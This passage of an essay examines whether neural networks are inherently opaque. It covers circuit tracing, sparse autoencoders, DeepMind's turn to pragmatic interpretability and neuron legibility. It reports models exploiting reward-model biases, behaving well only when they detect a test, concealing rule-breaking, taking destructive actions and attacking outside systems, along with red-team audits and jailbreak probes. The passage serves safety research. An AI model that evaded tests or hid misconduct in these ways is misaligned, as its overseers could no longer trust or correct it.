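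Ball moves too quickly from emergence to irreducibility. Ball's own examples of emergent order include crystals, yet physicists can describe the repeating arrangement of atoms in a crystal very briefly. Training may also settle on processes that have shortcuts, as Rule 150 does, and people can find out whether this happens only by studying trained networks.

### Predicting every output and understanding a mechanism

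Irreducibility limits prediction, but people can understand a mechanism without being able to predict everything it does. A person can learn Rule 30 in a minute and explain why a cell is black by pointing to the three cells above it. Finding the colour of a cell in the millionth line is much harder. Wolfram makes the same distinction, and suspects that the rules underlying complex behaviour are "often extremely simple" even when their consequences take enormous effort to work out.

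Neural networks present almost the reverse difficulty, because anyone with a copy of the loan network can predict its answer exactly by running it for a fraction of a second. But people lack high-level understanding of the network, and according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), such understanding does not obviously follow from complete knowledge of the implementation. A defender of the limit view can therefore say that knowing Rule 30 is like knowing the formula for a neuron, which nobody disputes that we know, and that the patterns built from it may have no short description.

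Some patterns may be irreducible, but they can still have a working explanation, which has to hold only within stated bounds. For example, an AI agent might spend hours tidying a company's files, and nobody may be able to predict its thousandth action without running it that far. Its engineers could still identify the circuit that makes it ask permission before deleting anything, and test whether the circuit works.

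### Learning as a complex dynamical system

Even researchers who can read a finished network may not understand how training produced it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, call this learning opacity. They treat training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how a state changes over time. The state is the full list of weights, and each step changes every weight w by the rule

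new w = old w − ε × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where ε is a small number that sets the size of the step. Stein and Raidl argue that this process shares three properties with complex systems in nature, and that each makes it harder to understand.

Small differences at the start can lead to large differences later. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with the formula xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), a version of one biologists use to model population sizes. Starting from 0.51, it gives about 0.530 after ten rounds, but starting from 0.52 it gives about 0.996. In networks, the important choice is how widely engineers spread the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network settled on a solution with one spread but not with another. Engineers know the starting weights exactly, whereas meteorologists can only measure the atmosphere approximately. Yet engineers often cannot predict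 even roughly what a given choice will do.

Training also involves feedback. The slope for one weight depends on the other weights, so every change alters the slopes that determine the next changes. Stein and Raidl suggest this is one reason researchers struggle to find a usable formula for the detailed course of training. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results, and some of those results have failed to replicate.

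The third property is sensitivity to the training data and its order. Stein and Raidl describe another experiment in which an imperceptible change to one training image flipped a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Engineers could not remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn. A network that was insensitive to its data, for instance, would learn nothing from it. Stein and Raidl therefore conclude that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible". They attribute this to the structure of machine learning and explicitly not to human cognitive limits. But the two are hard to separate. A mind that could track billions of interacting weights could foresee the outcome, so the structure is opaque to researchers partly because of their cognitive limits.

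The conclusion also applies more to a network's history than to the finished network. The researchers who explained the exclusive-or network of the 1980s did not need to foresee how its 558 rounds of training would go. Sensitivity can even help people learn about training. Some of the researchers who found that the spread of starting weights matters also worked out better spreads by calculating how signals grow or fade from layer to layer. Stein and Raidl themselves see promise in coarse-graining, or describing a system by a few large-scale quantities. For example, ecologists cannot follow every hunt, but two equations can describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall.

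### How astronomers work with methods they cannot follow

Scientists often rely on processes that are opaque in Humphreys's sense. According to Crooked Timber, physicists kept using Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from large numbers of random trials, even when these were inscrutable in practice. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine a current example, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines signals from radio telescopes around the world into images of black holes. To interpret an image, for example to estimate the black hole's mass, astronomers use simulations of hot plasma in very strong gravity. These simulations involve more steps than anyone could follow.

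The astronomers can produce the images without these simulations. The telescopes collect such sparse data that many pictures would fit it, so the astronomers run several algorithms that fill the gaps in different ways. They trust the features that the algorithms agree on, such as a ring, and treat bright spots that shift between algorithms as artefacts.

Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust opaque machine-learning methods on similar grounds. Astronomers should train a method on a wide range of physical possibilities, track the biases it may introduce, and test it on objects they have already studied by other means. To use it in unfamiliar cases, they need independent methods that lead to the same result.

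A search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive worked in roughly this way. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and scientists used them to train a neural network. The network picked out 2,487 possible new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. They could judge how reliable the network was without knowing how it recognised a trail.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people should never rely on an opaque system. It does not answer Yampolskiy's claim, which is about explanation. People affected by a decision may want reasons as well as reliability. Doboszewski and Elder note that astronomy is an easier case because a biased result is unlikely to seriously harm anyone.

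Opacity becomes a practical problem for astronomers when their results are wrong. No plasma simulation of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, has matched all 11 observational constraints. Six models seemed to succeed at first, but each failed at least one constraint in longer simulations. The astronomers could not tell whether the models lacked some physics, a constraint was wrong, or the numerical methods were at fault. Doboszewski and Elder find this opacity "quite worrisome" and think researchers should open this particular black box. Comparing the simulations with observations revealed a problem, but to fix it the astronomers need to know which of their assumptions caused it.

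## Anthropic's 2027 goal and Google DeepMind's narrower one

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, put dates on the view that AI opacity is temporary. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which he called an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The problems he meant include tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

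Engineers could reach both targets without completely explaining any model. They would need working explanations of the dangerous behaviour and a way to tell how much of it they had missed. The second requirement is hard to meet because nobody has a full list of a model's problems to compare with the ones found. Amodei also describes a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, which is much more than either target requires.

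The research still had far to go by Amodei's own estimates. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. On that estimate, researchers had found at most 3 percent of Sonnet's features. They had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, while Amodei expects a model to contain millions.

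Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had a commercial interest in optimism. The company planned to use interpretability for a "unique advantage" in industries that especially value explanations of decisions, and it was investing in interpretability start-ups. Amodei also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the 2027 goal was partly a deadline. He supported limits on chip exports to China, arguing that a lead of a year or two would give the research time to mature. But the optimism also rested on experiments, and Anthropic had published the most important of them a month earlier.

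### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Most single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million features. A person can label many of these features by reading the passages that activate them. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered the activity of later features and the chance of each possible answer. They then deleted the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand until the diagram was small enough to read.

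One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this from a similar sentence in its training data, but the diagram has intermediate steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate "say a capital" features. These make the name of any capital city a more likely answer.
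3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.
4. The "say Austin" features make "Austin" the most likely next word.

This diagram describes the imitation, so the researchers checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

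That answer is hard to explain unless the model represents the state as a step between the city and the capital. But the researchers also found that the Dallas features directly raise the chance of "Austin", so describing the computation only as moving from city to state to capital is accurate but incomplete.

Some circuits were less predictable. Given a first line of verse that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line, though Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it got there. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

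The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even the diagrams for those examples cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They contain error terms that nobody can interpret, which stand for whatever the imitation gets wrong. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe what the model does.

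A defender of the limit view would expect exactly that of a complete explanation. The Dallas circuit is a good working explanation because it predicted the effects of changes before the researchers made them. But it is narrow, and someone who understands it still knows little about how the same model writes a computer program.

### Searching a model for a planted flaw

Researchers don't have a full list of a model's problems, but they can plant a problem themselves and test whether others can find it. Amodei describes an experiment in which a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

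Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in a model deliberately trained to cater to the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One bias favours chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The researchers found that features for the biases were active in every conversation. In an answer that mentioned job placement rates, the model changed the subject to voting or calling the emergency services. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, only 3 of 50 sampled answers mentioned the emergency number and none mentioned voting.

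The same circuit contributed less to the soup answer. "Chocolate" came mostly from ordinary recipe features, which training had apparently connected directly to that word. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who traced only the bias circuit would have missed the larger cause.

The blue teams' success is also less impressive than it seems. Sam Marks, who worked on the experiment, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that this was because the researchers had a set of training documents, a small fraction of which were obviously suspicious. If a flaw arose by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

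Lindsey and colleagues saw "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that mattered in a safety check, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe. They published this a month before Amodei set out the 2027 goal, and they hoped to fix this problem by improving the method.

### When a simpler method worked better

Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well these worked on a practical task, recognising when a chatbot's user is asking for something harmful. They used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models.

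The simple method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number from one layer of the network by a weight learned from labelled examples, then adds up the results. A high total means the request is probably harmful. The probe can be used without knowing what any of the numbers represent. For the other method, the researchers used an autoencoder to split the same layer's activity into features, and classified each prompt by one feature or a small set of them. They expected this method to do better on unfamiliar prompts because they thought a classifier built from a few real concepts would be less likely to depend on accidents of the training data.

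The researchers trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks absent from the training set and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding question in capital letters.

They measured each classifier by the probability that it would score a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The linear probe got 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a single feature could not fit the training prompts. Those that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Adapting the autoencoders to chat conversations closed only about half of that gap.

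Some of the shortfall came from information the autoencoder lost. The researchers rebuilt the layer's activity from the features and trained a linear probe on the rebuilt version. That probe scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activity.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. When they looked at which features best separated the two groups of prompts, they noticed that only the harmless group contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data, which probably made the linear probe look better. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match autoencoders at finding such flaws too.

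Researchers disagreed about what the harmful-intent result meant. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that perfectly split a model's activity into understandable features might not produce a better classifier, so the test did not show that autoencoders fail to find the model's concepts. Another participant suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the human labels. A linear probe learns the human concept directly, but understanding the model requires finding the model's own. A fairer test would be to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request.

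DeepMind's side replied that the change of mind had never rested on one experiment. They said autoencoders had also disappointed on other tasks, and that good uses for them should be easier to find if they were as good as people had hoped. Smith and colleagues went further, doubting whether a model has a set of "true concepts" to find. Their results cannot settle that question. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* allows that some future form of autoencoder might be useful even if the current ones are not.

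### DeepMind's turn to partial understanding

Smith and colleagues made autoencoders a lower priority, and the team soon began to doubt its larger aim too. In May 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in a personal post that no current line of research would provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers cannot easily prove that something is absent. Even if they understood 99 percent of a model and found no circuit for deception, there could still be one in the remaining 1 percent.

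Nanda suspected that human researchers would not overcome these difficulties however far the field progressed, which is a version of the limit view. He was not very confident of this, and he made an exception for research by large numbers of advanced AI systems because he felt unable to predict its effects. He still wanted companies to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin that July, he said that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people get by, provided that other techniques cover what is missed.

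In December 2025 the whole team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Instead, it would work on problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI and judge its progress by tasks with measurable results.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (harmful conduct its makers did not intend), the rate unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded its internal activity on two prompts, one implying a test and one implying a real user, and took the difference. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activity during tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

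In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concluded that this simple subtraction had worked without any help from years of ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda considers sparse autoencoders good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

The Sonnet case also shows a drawback of settling for partial understanding. The subtracted activity might have contained something besides test recognition, and removing that other part might have caused some of the bad behaviour. A full account of the mechanism would show whether this happened. The DeepMind team thought it unlikely here but important to check.

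### Whether the change concedes a limit

The DeepMind team asked itself, "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", and answered, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". But it said it could not rule out achieving more ambitious goals with time and investment.

Most of the team's reasons concern schedules and tools. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that human-level AI will arrive in two to five. It found that autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Modern models also work through long tasks with outside tools, so researchers have to explain far more than a single next word. A team with a century to work could accept all these points and still aim for a complete explanation.

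One of the team's reasons supports the limit view. The team suspects that the main features of a network's behaviour come from a legible structure, but that its performance also depends on a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics". It thinks interpretability has succeeded so far by concentrating on the legible part, and it is willing to ignore the tail even if that means "inherently incomplete understanding". This resembles Lillicrap and Kording's argument that networks work well because they have absorbed a vast number of separate facts. But the team reports only that researchers have made little progress on the tail, not that people are incapable of understanding it.

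A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The Google DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and says its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. They recommend more practical work mainly because they think too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work. If most laboratories make the same choice and stop looking for complete explanations, the lack of one in 2035 will be a poor reason to think that none is possible.

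### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the field was wrong to expect mechanisms a person could follow. They compare neural networks to the weather, living things and the human mind, which all have huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by listing each brain cell's contribution. People often cannot explain their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it.

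Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare the size of a model with that of an explanation. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, making it about a billion times smaller. If a model could be compressed that much, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller one in the first place. Like Yampolskiy, they hold that a shorter explanation has to leave something out, and they add that the unusual cases it omits are often where an AI system becomes dangerous.

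Hendrycks and Hiscott support the argument with the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components explained the model's performance less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from a decade of interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. It treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit, and researchers use it to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty without tracing circuits.

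The comparison of sizes is a good argument against short complete explanations, but not against working ones. The account of the Dallas circuit is about a paragraph long, and nobody proposes using it in place of the model. The comparison with the weather is weaker, because meteorologists explain storms by mechanisms. Warm, moist air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses, and the heat this releases drives the air higher. A storm is too complex to explain molecule by molecule, but that does not rule out a mechanism at a higher level. Interpretability researchers have already moved up from neurons to features and groups of features, and Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology, which has explained a great deal about complex organisms by studying their parts.

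A reader who had studied a small language model made a related point in reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott. Of 15 features that had looked meaningful, 13 had almost no effect when removed one at a time. But some groups of features that were active together were interpretable and had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. If this holds for larger models, tracing mechanisms and studying broad patterns differ less sharply than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest.

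Lindsey and colleagues give another reason to keep studying the parts. Researchers may be able to test a hypothesis about a model with a simple tool such as a linear probe, but thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest step. Someone who had never considered that a model might choose its rhyme at the line break would have had no reason to look for the rhyming word there.

Marks argues that an account need not be exhaustive to be worth having, and that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. By this standard, some evidence supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. The linear probe for harmful intent and the subtraction in Sonnet 4.5 both worked by using broad patterns of activity, as the two recommend, and neither required identifying a circuit. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases also remains a serious difficulty for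 the 2027 goal. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the legible part of a network, but he is not sure.

### The 2027 goal in late 2026

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model, and its 2026 system cards contained findings that nobody could have obtained by reading a model's answers. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that spring, reports that when the model broke rules, researchers regularly found internal signs of violation and concealment, even where its written reasoning gave no hint of them. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity marked those actions as transgressive at the time.

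The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports a result from the June card on coding exercises in which a model had a strong opportunity to cheat its grader. In about 24 percent of these training episodes, researchers found internal signs that the model was representing itself as being graded, almost always without any mention in its written reasoning. This is progress on detection, but the figure measures how often one sign appeared, while the goal concerns the share of all problems that researchers catch.

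The evidence on that question is less encouraging. Before releasing Mythos Preview to its own staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen parallel assessments by specialists in alignment, interpretability and security. The assessments missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light later. On 1 September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in tests of models' hacking abilities. If Anthropic could reliably detect most problems, it should have been less exposed to such surprises. The rating for the next models was still "low" in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it but complained that such ratings ultimately depend on the company's impressions.

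Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, became less confident over the same period. In November 2025 he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people could still understand what current models were doing "by directly reviewing it", with AI assistance for very long records. By September 2026 he was warning, in a remark quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard". He wrote that auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability, to keep up. This implies that he did not think interpretability already detected most problems.

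The amount of evidence is part of the difficulty. Axios also describes how OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company's systems in July 2026 while trying to solve a coding test. The agents left so much material that the human investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

As of December 2026, Anthropic had not reached its goal. The deadline is either weeks or a year away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start of that year or its end. Missing it would be weak evidence for the limit view, because the models changed while researchers were learning to interpret them. The Dallas circuit is as clear as it was in 2025, but auditors must now examine systems that act for hours and often behave differently when being tested. Auditors may also have less written reasoning to check, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the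 most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

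## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Neuron 55 in its layer 4e responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this neuron standard evidence that networks mix unrelated features together.

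Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons make circuits hard to trace, because a strong output from neuron 55 could mean a cat or a car. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who found the circuit, thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could retrieve it. They found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret.

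### How three features fit into two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form. An example with two neurons shows how it works.

Treat the outputs of the two neurons as a position on a sheet of paper. Two features could have one axis each. But the network can also fit in a third feature if it represents each one by an arrow of length 1 and puts 120 degrees between the arrows:

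- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's output by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the results. The neurons in this example can have negative outputs. A picture of only a cat gives the outputs 1 and 0, so the readings are 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for tree. If the network then replaces negative numbers with zero, the readings become the correct values 1, 0 and 0.

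A picture with a cat and a car gives the outputs 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are now 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for car and −1 for tree. After the cut-off, the network correctly finds no tree, but the readings for cat and car should each be 1. If the picture contains all three, the arrows cancel out and the network detects nothing.

Overlapping therefore works best for rare features. If each of the three features appears independently in one picture in 100, only about 1 percent of the pictures with any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, 57 percent do. In a network with thousands of neurons, far more arrows fit at nearly right angles to each other, and each overlap causes much smaller errors.

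Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The second one goes up for cars and down for trees. But the cat-and-car neuron doesn't prove superposition by itself, because a network can have polysemantic neurons without it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more features than the network has dimensions. Suppose two neurons store two features, with the arrows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the arrows are at right angles, so the readings are always exact.

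If superposition is common, studying neurons one at a time is nearly hopeless. The network could have overlapped its features in many almost equally good ways, so the features that share a neuron need not be related. Researchers would first have to separate the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

### The V shape

In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the evidence he had helped to make famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers had misread both of the classic examples. He now thinks neuron 55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, which cat faces and car fronts share. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), fox faces and rising flames or jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes usually suppress it.

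People can find something in common between almost any two objects if they look, so the flames are better evidence than the cats and cars. A flame has little in common with a cat except its outline. The neuron's weaker response to round shapes is also evidence, because a neuron that simply stored cats and cars together would have no obvious reason to respond less to round shapes.

A flaw in the researchers' tools had probably hidden the pattern. To see what a neuron detects, they used a program that adjusted a picture until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that InceptionV1's training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the program follow the internal activity that real photographs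 cause. They also looked for the pictures that suppress a neuron most.

The dog neurons in the other example turned out to detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. A car seen from the front fits that description, and the signal goes to both the car and the dog classifiers. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

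This fits Hill's warning about looking for familiar concepts inside networks, since the researchers thought in terms of animals and vehicles while the neuron responded to geometry. But people already had the geometric concept that correctly described what the neuron responded to.

### Neurons with offshoots

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one thing, then to others that develop from it. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

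This is a plausible account of how the mixture arose, but it makes "readable" harder to define. Enough small steps could take a neuron from responding to almost any one thing to responding to almost any other. 高 gives the example of a neuron that begins with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up also responding to broccoli. A person who knows that history understands why the neuron responds to both, but still cannot tell from a strong output which of them the network has detected. Nanda objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

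Cammarata blames the disorder in InceptionV1's last layer on the network's design. He trained a version with later design improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100 percent. DeepTech深科技 identifies the new design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections, or paths that let a signal bypass a layer. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for all kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds.

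The design must have made a large difference, because the original InceptionV1 learned from the same data and its last layer was a mess, even though that layer feeds directly into labels that people chose. When Cammarata retrains the original design, the deep layers still come out messy, although he can trace even their worst neurons as they grow into neighbouring territory. Engineers apparently made this kind of network easier to understand by accident, while trying to make deep layers learn better.

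Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, these 10 should have become heavily mixed. Instead they detected broader features, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

That counts against the simplest version of superposition, but the test was not ideal. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, and as the cat, car and tree example shows, overlap helps mainly with features that are rarely active together. A network could therefore represent curves without overlap and still use it for thousands of obscure facts.

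### From 1.7 percent to roughly 90 percent

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, based on how each neuron responded to text. The researchers then tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The results were discouraging. By the researchers' most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. The same year, Anthropic researchers had neurons in a tiny language model rated on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

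A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each direction is called a pole. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

The two measurements differ in nearly every way, so they don't show that neurons have become 50 times more interpretable. One covers whole neurons in GPT-2, and the other covers poles in a newer and far larger model. GPT-4 only summarised examples, whereas today's AI agents also trace a neuron's connections, design experiments and look for counterexamples. The figures also measure different properties. The 1.7 percent depended on how well an explanation predicted activity, while the 90 percent is an estimate of how many jobs a pole has. A pole could have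 one clear job and still be hard to predict. To measure progress, researchers would have to run both sets of tools on the same model and score them in the same way.

The 90 percent figure also depends on how researchers treat weak activity. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of that era. Cammarata says that whether this is one job or several is partly a matter of taste, and that he restored the number because early reviewers felt "unanchored" without one. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activity, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

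A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new. DeepTech深科技 describes one in which AI agents studied 200 randomly chosen neurons, then wrote some passages meant to activate each neuron and others with a similar meaning that were not meant to. Among the explanations the researchers could evaluate, 76 percent of the first kind of passage produced strong activity, compared with 11 percent of the second. The explanations clearly contained information, but an engineer who relied on one would still often be wrong.

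### How many neurons a model needs for one word

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model. Its neurons form many groups, called experts, and a component called a router chooses only a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word).

In each layer, the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. This suggests that people can ignore most weak activity, which is the hardest kind to describe.

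Tigges and colleagues then traced which parts of the model activate each neuron and which parts use its output. They grouped each neuron's activity into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that greatly outweighed the others. But they concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

They also tested descriptions written by AI agents. Given only a description, a second AI model could tell passages that the neuron would respond to from random text with 95 percent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since a description as loose as "American places" might be enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with guesses based on the description. The guesses repaired 73 percent of the damage that could in principle be repaired this way.

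All the sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measurement to 23 open models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and asked how many neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about 20-fold. The number rose with size in all four families of dense models, which have no router:

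| Model family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line description that took ten seconds to read, reading them all would take almost 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks. That would cover a single token, with slightly worse predictions than the real model makes. In practice, a person would look only at the neurons that mattered most for a particular question, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas circuit. This can give a working but incomplete explanation.

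The follow-up also qualifies the original figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all the active neurons together brings this down to 12 percent for the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already grouped similar tokens. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Despite its title, the follow-up does not test whether the remaining neurons are readable. Its authors plan a separate study of the 90 percent estimate.

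### Readable neurons and the connections between them

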